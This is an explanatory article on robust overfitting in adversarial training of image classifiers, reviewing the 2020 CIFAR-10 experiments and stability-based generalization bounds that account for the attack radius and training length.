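# Stability, expressivity and linear-model theories of robust overfitting

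## What is robust overfitting, and what must a theory of it explain?

Robust overfitting is a failure of adversarial training, the usual method of making neural networks resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. During training, the network's error under attack keeps falling on the training images, but on new images it falls for a while and then rises, so the finished network is less robust than an earlier version of itself. This rarely happens in ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and measured it on four image datasets. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists it as a central failure mode of adversarial training.

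Adversarial training is meant to cure a weakness that became widely known through *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the change to an image that most increases a network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) then gave a single-step method for creating them. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, and then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked this way, with an average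 confidence of 97.6%.

The perturbation radius ε is the size of the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 levels. Radii in the two norms are not comparable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a change with ℓ2 norm 1.74, whereas ℓ2 experiments on such images often use a radius of about 0.5.

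### Adversarial training and its attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. For a network with parameters θ and n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, adversarial training looks for

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss and δᵢ the perturbation of the i-th image. The inner maximum is the adversarial loss, the worst that an attacker can do to that image within the radius. The outer minimum is training.

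Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD starts from a random perturbation inside the allowed region and repeats

δ ← clip(δ + a · sign(∇ₓℓ), −ε, ε),

with a small attack step a. Suppose the radius is 8 levels and a is 2. A pixel that starts 3 levels above its true value, and whose gradient keeps pointing upwards, moves to 5, to 7, and then to 9, which the clipping pulls back to 8. After a fixed number of rounds, often ten, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images and updates θ. It then attacks the next batch afresh, because a perturbation that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

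PGD finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. But *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a network that classified 52.5% of test images correctly under 20 steps of PGD and only 47.5% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of several attacks. Every robust error measured with a particular attack is therefore an underestimate.

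### A gap is not yet a rise

Clean error is the share of unperturbed images that a network misclassifies. Robust error is the share of images that it misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation. Both can be measured on training or test data. The robust generalization gap is robust test error minus robust training error at a given point in training. Robust overfitting occurs when robust test error rises as training continues, while robust training error keeps falling.

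The gap can become very large without any such movement. The invented figures below, in per cent, show two runs with identical robust training error.

| Epoch | Training error, both runs | Test error, run A | Gap, run A | Test error, run B | Gap, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 62 | 2 | 62 | 2 |
| 100 | 40 | 52 | 12 | 48 | 8 |
| 150 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 52 | 32 |
| 200 | 5 | 49 | 44 | 56 | 51 |

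Run A ends with a gap of 44 points, but its test error never rises, so stopping it early would be a mistake. Run B overfits from epoch 100 on, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Since test error equals training error plus the gap, it rises exactly when the gap grows by more than training error falls. In the last 50 epochs, training error falls by 15 points in both runs, while the gap grows by 14 points in run A and 19 in run B. Proving that the gap grows with training time is therefore not enough to explain why test error rises. The explanation also requires comparing that growth with the fall in training error.

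The literature often blurs this distinction. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) uses "robust overfitting" to mean the gap itself, and *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) does the same in places. *Does Order Matter* (2026) treats robust overfitting and the gap as closely related but separate phenomena, which is the safer usage.

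### The experiment of 2020

Rice and colleagues repeated the best-known experiment of Mądry and colleagues and ran it to the end. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as *frog* and *truck*. They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, here with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. The attack was PGD with ten steps of 2/255 inside an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Training lasted 200 epochs. The learning rate (the step size α of the parameter updates) started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150.

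Robust test error fell to 43.2% just after the first drop, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, while clean test error went from 13.9% to 13.4%. The same pattern, with some differences that matter below, appeared on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and the much larger ImageNet. The table gives test errors in per cent, where "best" is the point in training with the lowest robust test error.

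| Data and attack | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

The ImageNet row is the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and its error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

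Overfitting in the strict sense, meaning the late rise in robust test error, accounts for only a small part of the final gap between robust training and test error on CIFAR-10. Li and Li trained a slightly deeper Wide ResNet for 200 epochs and reached a robust training accuracy of 99.57%. With the same architecture, radius and number of epochs, Wang and colleagues measured a robust test error of 43.4% at best and 51.5% at the end. Together, the two runs give a final gap of about 51 points, of which the late rise contributes 8.

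Rice and colleagues also distinguish robust overfitting from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained against a weak one-step attack learns to resist only that attack. Catastrophic overfitting can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images, whereas robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and is visible only on held-out images. In practice, the remedy is early stopping. When 1,000 images were set aside to decide when to stop, a smaller network reached 46.9% robust test error, compared with 46.7% at its best checkpoint. Weight penalties and data augmentation, each used alone, did no better than early stopping.

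### The facts to be explained

Standard training under the same schedule hardly shows the effect. Wang and colleagues varied the attack radius ε from 0 (standard training) to 20/255 in one set-up, and saw little or no deterioration when ε was small. They argue that this counts against explanations borrowed from standard training, such as the memorisation of random labels, which would predict overfitting with or without an attacker. The objection seems right, and it applies to any theory that does not depend on ε.

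The gap also grows with ε, and as ε goes to zero it shrinks to the ordinary gap of standard training, as Xiao and colleagues point out. The late rise also gets worse at larger radii, up to a point. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, compared radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found the rise mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. Xiao and colleagues found that robust test accuracy declined faster at larger radii up to 10/255. In the experiment of Wang and colleagues, the rise peaked near 10/255 and then shrank, which they attributed to attacks too strong for the network to fit even on its training images. A bound that only increases with ε can at best match the trend in the rise up to that peak.

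A theory must also explain why robust overfitting in the CIFAR-10 experiments starts soon after the first learning-rate decay. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, saw it start then even with a cruder attack of three PGD steps, and the network of Wei and colleagues was most robust at epoch 108 of 200. When Wang and colleagues moved the decay to different epochs, the start of overfitting moved with it, and when they removed the decay, overfitting did not occur. Larger drops in the learning rate made it worse.

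The drop in learning rate may not itself be the cause. Rice and colleagues tried schedules that lower the rate gradually and still saw overfitting. On SVHN, where they started at 0.01, test error rose before any decay. Xiao and colleagues found that robust test accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 at a fixed rate of 0.01, which the usual schedule reaches only after epoch 100. These results would fit an explanation in which overfitting depends on the learning rate being below some threshold, as Rice and colleagues suggest for SVHN. A theory would then have to explain why smaller steps do more harm, when one might expect them to do less because they move the parameters less.

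Finally, clean accuracy usually does not fall along with robust accuracy during adversarial training. In the smaller network of Wang and colleagues, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.5% to 46.2% between the best and the final epoch, while clean accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.7%. Early stopping therefore gives up some clean accuracy to keep the robust accuracy, as *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) notes. There are exceptions in the table above, where clean error got worse on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 under the ℓ2 attack. Clean accuracy is also lower than under standard training from the start; Mądry and colleagues report 95.2% for a standard network and 87.3% for its adversarially trained counterpart.

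### Some vocabulary from optimization

Most of the theories make assumptions about how the loss changes when the parameters change. A loss is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if moving the parameters by a distance r never changes the loss by more than L·r. It is smooth with constant β if such a move never changes its gradient by more than β·r. The function |θ| is Lipschitz but not smooth, because even the smallest step across zero changes its slope from −1 to +1. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum.

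Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the algorithm that does the training. At step t it draws one training example z, or a small batch, and updates

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇h(θₜ; z),

where h is the loss in use, in adversarial training the adversarial loss. With batches of 128 images, the 200 epochs of Rice and colleagues come to T ≈ 78,000 such steps.

*Train faster, generalize better* (2015) proves that when a loss is smooth and convex, small enough SGD steps on the same example never move two sets of parameters further apart. For example, the loss h(θ) = βθ²/2 has gradient βθ, so a step of size α turns θ into (1 − αβ)θ. Two runs that start a distance r apart therefore end up |1 − αβ|·r apart, which is no more than r as long as α ≤ 2/β. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so a theorem that assumes convexity applies to such networks only by analogy.

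### Three families of theory

Some explanations focus on what the network learns. Wei and colleagues argue that late in training it drops features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, while Wang and colleagues argue that it memorises fragile patterns in the attacked training images. Three other families rely mainly on proof. Stability theories, such as those of Xiao and colleagues and of Tian and Mao, measure how much the trained network would change if one training example were different. Expressivity theories, such as that of Li and Li, count the parameters a network needs to be robust on new images and compare that number with the number needed for less demanding tasks. The third family replaces the deep network or its data with a simpler case that can be analysed exactly: a linear model, Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, or a network so wide that its training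 becomes almost linear.

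## Why would a non-smooth loss make training less stable?

Stability theories compare two training runs with the same random choices. One uses a training set S of n examples, and the other uses S′, which is S with one example replaced by another from the same source. If the two models have nearly the same loss on every possible input, no single example had much influence on either of them, which limits how far a model can have fitted the quirks of its training set.

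Formally, an algorithm A is uniformly stable with constant γ if, for all sets S and S′ that differ in one example and for every example z,

E[h(A(S); z) − h(A(S′); z)] ≤ γ.

Here h is still the loss in use, A(S) is the set of parameters that A returns after training on S, and E is the average over A's random choices.

### From stability to the gap

A small γ guarantees a small expected gap between test loss and training loss, and the proof takes only a few lines. Draw one fresh example z′, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set S with z′ in place of its i-th example zᵢ. Since zᵢ and z′ come from the same distribution, exchanging them changes no expected value:

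E h(A(S); zᵢ) = E h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′).

The left side is the expected training loss on the i-th example. The expected test loss is E h(A(S); z′), because z′ is not in S. Test loss therefore exceeds training loss on that example by

E[h(A(S); z′) − h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)].

This expression compares two training sets that differ in one example, so it is at most γ. Averaging over all i gives the result.

The proof works for any loss h, including the adversarial loss, but it concerns average loss rather than the share of misclassified images. It also gives only an upper bound on the gap, so the gap need not grow even if γ grows with the number of steps T.

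### The smooth case

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer bound γ for SGD on a convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth loss when the step size α is at most 2/β. They track the distance δₜ between the parameters of the two runs. Both runs start from the same point, so δ₀ = 0, and at each step both use the example at the same position in their training sets.

With probability 1 − 1/n, that position holds an example that the two sets share. Let θ and θ′ be the current parameters of the two runs, and g and g′ their gradients on this example. After the step,

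δₜ₊₁² = δₜ² − 2α⟨g − g′, θ − θ′⟩ + α²‖g − g′‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. For a convex loss this inner product is never negative, so the middle term can only bring the runs closer together, while the last term can only drive them apart. Smoothness decides which of the two is larger. A loss that is both convex and smooth satisfies

⟨g − g′, θ − θ′⟩ ≥ ‖g − g′‖²/β,

and the middle term then outweighs or equals the last one whenever α ≤ 2/β. A shared example never pushes the runs apart. This is the one step of the proof that needs smoothness.

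With probability 1/n, the runs reach the example in which the sets differ. Each run moves by at most αL, possibly in opposite directions, so δ grows by at most 2αL. The average growth per step is 2αL/n, and the expected distance after T steps is at most 2αLT/n. By the Lipschitz condition, a distance of δ between the parameters changes the loss by at most Lδ, so

expected gap ≤ 2L²Tα/n.

If each step uses one example, T/n is the number of epochs. Ten epochs with α = 0.01 and L = 1 give a bound of 0.2, however many parameters the model has.

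Hardt and colleagues prove two variants. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some fixed γ₀ > 0 everywhere, even steps on shared examples bring the runs closer together, and the bound becomes 2L²/(γ₀n), which does not grow with T. If the loss is not convex, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αβ. The proof for this case requires step sizes that shrink like c/t for some constant c, and gives a bound of order T^(1 − 1/(βc+1))/n. Both variants assume smoothness. *Stability of SGD* (2021), which gives the first lower bounds on the uniform stability of SGD for smooth losses, concludes that a theory of generalization in deep learning needs additional assumptions.

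### How a maximum creates a kink

Suppose the ordinary loss is convex, L-Lipschitz and smooth in the parameters for every fixed input. The adversarial loss is the maximum of this loss over all allowed perturbations of the input. Taking the maximum preserves convexity and the Lipschitz constant, but it can remove smoothness. The gradient of the adversarial loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation, so it can jump when a tiny change in the parameters makes a different perturbation the worst one.

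A classifier with a single parameter w is enough to show this. It computes the score wx for an input x with label y = ±1, and its logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−ywx)). An attacker who may shift x by up to ε does the most harm by lowering ywx by ε|w|, which gives the adversarial loss

h(w) = log(1 + exp(−ywx + ε|w|)).

The worst shift is −yε for positive w and +yε for negative w. At w = 0 the input doesn't affect the score, so every shift gives the same loss. The slope of h jumps by ε there, from (−yx − ε)/2 just to the left of zero to (−yx + ε)/2 just to the right.

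With yx = 1, ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the two runs have slopes of about −0.75 at w = −0.01 and −0.25 at w = 0.01. One step on this shared example moves them to about 0.065 and 0.035, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.03. Without the attacker, both slopes would be about −0.5 and the runs would stay about 0.02 apart. The central step in the proof of Hardt and colleagues fails here, even though both runs use the same data.

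In linear regression the kinks are more numerous. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, consider the squared error of a linear model with weights θ. Under an ℓ2 attack, the adversarial loss is

(|x·θ − y| + ε‖θ‖₂)²,

which has one kink at θ = 0 and others wherever x·θ = y, that is, wherever the model fits the unperturbed example exactly. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the sum of the absolute weights takes the place of ‖θ‖₂, and the loss also has a kink wherever a single weight crosses zero. Xing and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is generally less stable under ℓ∞ attacks, the kind that most image experiments use.

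### What many kinks can do

A single kink in one dimension can push two training runs only a limited distance apart. If the slope jumps by J and the runs are a distance r apart on either side of the kink, one step leaves them about |r − αJ| apart, which is at most the larger of r and αJ. For the separation to build up, later kinks have to push the runs apart in new directions, which requires a model with many parameters.

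Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much damage is possible. They start from the same equation for δₜ₊₁² as above. Without smoothness, convexity still guarantees that the middle term does not push the runs apart, but it may be zero. Each gradient has length at most L, so ‖g − g′‖ is at most 2L, and a shared example can add up to 4α²L² to the squared distance. After T steps the squared distance is at most 4α²L²T, and the distance itself at most 2αL√T. Adding the effect of the differing example, they obtain

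expected distance ≤ 4L(α√T + αT/n).

Multiplying by L again gives a bound on the gap. Apart from a factor of two, the second term matches the smooth case. The first term is new and has no n in the denominator, so more data does not reduce it for fixed T and α. It is larger than the second term as long as T is below n², which is 2.5 billion steps for a training set of 50,000 images.

The lower bound has the same order, so a better proof cannot remove the extra term for general convex losses. In the construction of Bassily and colleagues, all parameters θ₁, …, θ_D start at zero, and every ordinary example has the loss

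max(0, θ₁ − ν, …, θ_D − ν)

with a tiny positive ν. If the training set contains only ordinary examples, all gradients are zero and the run never moves. The other training set contains one special example, whose gradient raises every parameter by slightly more than ν. Once SGD has drawn it, the maximum above is positive. The next ordinary example lowers one parameter by α, the one after that lowers a different parameter by α, and so on. Each step is at right angles to the earlier ones, so after j of them the run has moved a distance of about α√j. With α = 0.1, a hundred steps take it a distance of 1 from where it started.

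The construction needs at least T or 1/α² parameters, whichever is smaller, which is 100 in this example. Deep networks have far more. The construction is less realistic in that its runs start exactly at a point where many kinks meet. Bassily and colleagues acknowledge that random initialization would keep the runs away from this point, and they leave open whether a similar lower bound would hold in that case.

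The standard theory of a single pass over the data uses a step size α proportional to 1/√n. After T = n steps, the extra term α√T is then a constant, so the bound on the gap is no better than the trivial one. Bassily and colleagues recover a useful guarantee by taking n² steps with a step size proportional to n^(−3/2). For 50,000 images, this means 50,000 epochs with a step size of about 10⁻⁷, whereas adversarial training experiments usually run for 200 epochs and start with a step size of 0.1.

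A lower bound on stability shows only that the parameters can depend heavily on one example. The test loss might be unaffected. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) closes much of this gap in the argument. For non-smooth convex losses, it proves that the worst-case excess test loss from the second pass onwards is of order

1/(αT) + α√T.

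The first term falls as training continues, and the second rises. With α = 1/√n, one additional pass can raise the excess test loss from the best possible order, 1/√n, to a constant that does not shrink with n. Smooth convex losses overfit much more slowly. Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to explaining why test performance gets worse with further training, rather than just why there is a gap. However, it is a worst-case result over convex problems without an attacker.

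### Two results for adversarial training

Xing and colleagues applied the non-smooth theory to adversarial training. If the ordinary loss is convex and Lipschitz in the parameters, the adversarial loss is too, so the upper bound of Bassily and colleagues applies directly. Under that bound, the distance between the runs is at most of order L(α√T + αT/n).

For their lower bound, they wanted an ordinary loss that is itself smooth, so that all the instability comes from the attack. They rebuilt the example of Bassily and colleagues with a smoothed maximum, in which the attacker slightly shifts one coordinate of the input to control which parameter the next step lowers. The extra term of order α√T returns, whereas ordinary training on the same smooth loss would obey the bound of Hardt and colleagues. Adversarial training can therefore be much less stable than ordinary training on the same data.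 The theorem guarantees this for some loss and some radius, but not for every loss or for the losses of deep networks.

The upper bound also has a version for imperfect attacks such as PGD. It adds a term proportional to the attack's error times the sum of the step sizes, so training with better attacks should generalize better. Xing and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation, but it is weak evidence. In a linear regression with ε = 0.2, adding random errors to the attack raised the average gap in adversarial loss from 0.085 to 0.088, while the standard deviation over 100 repetitions was 0.18.

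Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, avoid the extra term by ruling out kinks. They study problems in which one player minimises a loss that another player maximises. In one of their algorithms, GDmax, the second player finds the exact maximum before every step of the first, which corresponds to adversarial training with a perfect attack. They assume that the loss is strongly concave in the second player's variables, here the perturbation. This means that the loss, as a function of the perturbation, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount μ. It therefore has a single peak, which shifts only a little when the parameters change a little. Because the worst perturbation cannot jump, the maximised loss stays smooth.

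The proof for smooth losses then applies. If the loss is also strongly convex in the parameters, the gap is at most 2L²/(μn), however long training lasts. If it is not convex in the parameters, but the step sizes shrink like c/t, the gap is at most of order T^(q/(q+1))/n. Here q = ℓc(1 + ℓ/(2μ)), and ℓ is the smoothness constant of the loss in parameters and perturbation together. A flatter dome (smaller μ) makes q larger, which brings the bound's growth closer to linear in T. Without strong concavity, the maximised loss is generally not smooth, so Farnia and Ozdaglar obtain no stability bound for GDmax.

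Adversarial training of classifiers does not satisfy this assumption. Even for the one-parameter classifier above, the logistic loss is convex rather than concave in the attacker's shift, so its maximum lies at one end of the allowed interval and jumps to the other end when the parameter changes sign. Xiao and colleagues also reject strong concavity as unrealistic. They add that the bound it gives has the same form as the bound for standard training, so it cannot explain why adversarially trained networks generalize so much worse.

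The two papers also disagree about strong attacks. Xing and colleagues infer from their bound that a stronger inner attack is better for generalization, but an experiment by Farnia and Ozdaglar might suggest the opposite. They trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Taking a hundred maximisation steps for every minimisation step led to a considerable generalization gap after 30,000 iterations, while taking a single step did not. This is poor evidence about robust overfitting, however, because the maximising player in a generative adversarial network has one set of parameters for the whole dataset, whereas the attacker in adversarial training chooses a separate perturbation for every image.

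### A bound without ε

To show how far the formulas are from practice, the table applies them to the CIFAR-10 schedule of Rice and colleagues, which cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The table assumes n = 50,000, batches of 128, plain SGD and L = 1. Because the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces αT, and the square root of the sum of their squares replaces α√T. Using batches does not change the bounds, because the differing example appears 128 times as often but has 1/128 of the weight.

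| Epoch | Bound on the gap, smooth loss | Bound on the gap, non-smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.078 | 56.1 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 79.4 |
| 150 | 0.164 | 79.6 |
| 200 | 0.165 | 79.6 |

A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a logistic loss of about 2.3, so the non-smooth bound would rule out almost nothing. The bound's size depends on L, which nobody knows for a deep network, but L² multiplies every entry equally and so doesn't affect the pattern over time. Both bounds grow almost entirely in the first 100 epochs, whereas robust overfitting in these experiments begins just after epoch 100. But with a constant learning rate the bounds keep rising, which is consistent with the decline in robust accuracy that Xiao and colleagues saw at a fixed rate of 0.01.

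The main objection, however, is that the bound of Xing and colleagues does not explicitly contain the attack radius ε. The actual gap shrinks to that of standard training as ε goes to zero, but Xiao and colleagues object that the bound is the same for an ε close to zero as for one of 16/255. The constant L can depend on ε, because it has to cover gradients at perturbed inputs, but it does not go to zero with ε. In the one-parameter example, it falls from |x| + ε to |x|. So at ε = 0 the theory gives a gap of order αT/n, and at any positive ε, however small, it adds a term of order α√T.

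The lower bound of Xing and colleagues is consistent with this objection. Their example uses a very small ε but produces large instability, because the ordinary loss is so sensitive to the input that shifting one coordinate by ε changes the gradient by an amount of order one. With a more sensitive loss, an even smaller ε would be enough. A bound without ε is therefore correct as a statement about all smooth losses together, but it is far too pessimistic for one fixed loss as ε shrinks.

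In their proof, Bassily and colleagues allow the two gradients on a shared example to differ by as much as 2L, the most that two gradients of length L can differ, so ε drops out. In the logistic example, two runs on either side of the kink have gradients that differ by only about ε. Xiao and colleagues replace 2L with a smaller jump of this kind and call the condition approximate smoothness.

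## How does the size of the perturbation enter the stability bound?

The size of the jump in the gradient of the adversarial loss depends on how far apart two allowed perturbations can be and on how much the parameter gradient changes with the input. Xiao and colleagues use this to derive a stability bound that contains ε.

### How far the gradient can jump

Let ℓ(θ; x) be the ordinary loss on an input x with a fixed label. Xiao and colleagues assume that ℓ is L-Lipschitz and β-smooth in θ. They also assume that if x changes by a distance r, measured in the norm that limits the attacker, the gradient of ℓ with respect to θ changes by at most L_z·r.

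Take two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and let x₁ and x₂ be the worst allowed inputs for each. The gradient of the adversarial loss h is the gradient of ℓ at the worst input, so

‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ₁; x₁) − ∇ℓ(θ₂; x₁)‖ + ‖∇ℓ(θ₂; x₁) − ∇ℓ(θ₂; x₂)‖.

In the first difference only the parameters change, which contributes at most β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. In the second only the input changes. Both x₁ and x₂ lie within ε of the original x, so they are at most 2ε apart, and

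‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η, with η = 2L_zε.

A loss with this property is approximately smooth. The condition is ordinary smoothness when η = 0, and every L-Lipschitz loss satisfies it when η = 2L.

The formula can be exact, as it is for the one-parameter logistic classifier. Near w = 0, the slope of the classifier's ordinary loss is about −yx/2, which changes by 1/2 per unit change in x. Taking L_z = 1/2 gives η = ε, the same jump as in the direct calculation.

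### From the jump to a bound on the gap

As before, two runs are at distance δₜ, and their next step uses a shared example. Their gradients g and g′ differ by s = ‖g − g′‖. If s ≤ η, the step increases the distance between the runs by at most αη.

For larger s, convexity and approximate smoothness together give

⟨g − g′, θ − θ′⟩ ≥ (s − η)²/β,

a weaker form of the inequality that kept the runs together in the smooth case. Write s = u + η. Approximate smoothness implies u ≤ βδₜ, and the equation for the squared distance becomes

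δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² − (2α/β)u² + α²(u + η)².

For α ≤ 1/β, the terms in u² sum to at most zero, and the cross term 2α²uη is at most 2αηδₜ. So δₜ₊₁² ≤ (δₜ + αη)², and the distance again grows by at most αη.

The differing example comes up with probability 1/n and adds at most 2αL, as before. Adding up all steps and multiplying by L gives the main result of Xiao and colleagues for convex losses:

expected gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n) Σαₜ.

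The data term, which contains 2L/n, is Hardt and colleagues' bound for standard training. The attack term, LηΣαₜ = 2LL_zεΣαₜ, is new. It disappears as ε goes to zero, which fixes the main defect of Xing and colleagues' bound.

If the attack is imperfect, ε in the bound becomes ε + Δε, where Δε is the largest distance between the perturbation found and the worst one. Since Δε is at most 2ε, a poor attack can triple the attack term but not change its order. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this reflects a weakness of their assumptions or of uniform stability. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends the convex analysis to decentralised training, where the bound also grows with ε and the sum of the step sizes.

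### A worked example

Let L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000, and take 78,200 steps of size 0.01, which is 200 epochs with batches of 128. The step sizes add up to 782, so the data term is 2 × 782/50,000 ≈ 0.03 and the attack term is 2 × (8/255) × 782 ≈ 49. A bound of 49 is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. The attack term passes 1 after about four epochs. It would equal the data term only if ε were 1/50,000, or about 0.005 of a single pixel level.

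Setting L_z to 1 may also be too low. In an image with 3,072 values, a change of size 1 in the ℓ∞ norm can have an ℓ2 norm of about 55. If the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance, L_z for an ℓ∞ attack can be as large as about 55.

The older bound for non-smooth convex losses still applies and is smaller for long runs. Its extra term is 4L²α√T, while the attack term is LηαT. With the numbers above, the two terms are equal at about 4,000 steps, or ten epochs.

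| Epoch | Data term | Attack term, LηαT | Non-smooth term, 4L²α√T | Sharper attack term, √2·Lηα√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 12.3 | 5.6 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.031 | 49.1 | 11.2 | 0.25 |

The last column comes from a small change to the proof, explained next.

### Growth like T or like √T?

Xiao and colleagues also give a lower bound on the distance between the two runs, of order

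ηα√T + LαT/n.

Multiplying the maximum in Bassily and colleagues' construction by η makes each kink change the gradient by an amount of order η.

From the two bounds, Xiao and colleagues conclude in their abstract that robust test accuracy falls at a speed between ε√T and εT. The theorems do not establish this, because the upper bound limits the gap in loss, the lower bound concerns the distance between parameters, and neither bounds test accuracy. The lower bound also uses a function constructed to be approximately smooth, not the adversarial version of a smooth loss. It therefore shows that approximate smoothness permits this distance between parameters, but not that an attacker with a small ε would cause it.

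The linear growth is not forced by the assumptions either. For α ≤ 1/β, the inequality for δₜ₊₁² above also implies

δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² + 2α²η² − α²(u − η)².

A shared example thus adds at most 2α²η² to the squared distance. (If s ≤ η, convexity alone limits the addition to α²η².) Over T steps, the shared examples add at most √2·ηα√T to the distance, and the differing example adds 2αLT/n on average, as before. The upper bound now has the same order as the lower bound. The original proof adds up the jumps as if each pushed the runs apart in the same direction, which convexity rules out.

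With this sharper attack term, the bound in the worked example falls from 49 to about 0.28, which is small enough to constrain a loss between 0 and 1. But this bound holds only for convex losses, and with L_z = 55 the attack term would rise to about 14.

### Without convexity

For a non-convex loss, a step on a shared example can add αη on top of the growth by a factor of 1 + αβ known from the smooth case. Xiao and colleagues keep the shrinking step sizes c/t of that case and assume a loss between 0 and B. With q = βc, they obtain

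expected gap ≤ [Bβ + (2L² + Lηn)T^q] / (β(n − 1)).

For large n, the part that contains η is close to LηT^q/β. Like the attack term in the convex case, it grows with T and doesn't shrink as n grows. The growth is linear in T when c = 1/β.

Under strong convexity, with curvature at least γ₀ everywhere, the bound becomes Lη/γ₀ + 2L²/(γ₀n), which does not depend on the number of steps. Xiao and colleagues infer that robust overfitting would then disappear, but adversarial training would still do worse than standard training by an amount of order η.

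None of these versions covers a typical deep network trained in the usual way. The non-convex theorem requires step sizes that experiments do not use. All versions also require the ordinary loss to be smooth, but ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, add kinks of their own. Xiao and colleagues cite results that very wide ReLU networks are nearly smooth.

### When to stop

A growing gap does not by itself make the test loss rise, so Xiao and colleagues add a bound on the optimization error, the distance between the training loss reached and the lowest possible one. Let D be the distance from the initial parameters to the best ones. For a constant step size and a convex loss, the excess test loss, measured from the best possible value, is at most

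LηTα + 2L²Tα/n + D²/(Tα) + L²α.

The term D²/(Tα) falls as training goes on, while the attack and data terms rise. The sum is smallest at

T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n)),

where it equals 2D√(Lη + 2L²/n) + L²α. Xiao and colleagues read the later increase as robust overfitting. In standard training η is zero, and with enough data the increase comes late and is slow.

With the constants of the worked example and D = 10, adversarial training should stop after about 4,000 steps, or ten epochs, and standard training after 158,000 steps, or roughly 400 epochs. The fortyfold difference does not depend on D. It suggests why early stopping helps adversarial training but matters little for standard training over the usual 200 epochs. Since nobody knows D, L or L_z for a deep network, Xiao and colleagues recommend using held-out data to find the stopping point, as Rice and colleagues did.

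The bound doesn't fully explain the rise, because an upper bound can increase while the test loss keeps falling. The optimization bound also holds for at least one set of parameters reached up to step T, which may not be the last. A good set reached by step T* is still among those reached by any later step, so the formula does not show that a longer run ends with a worse model.

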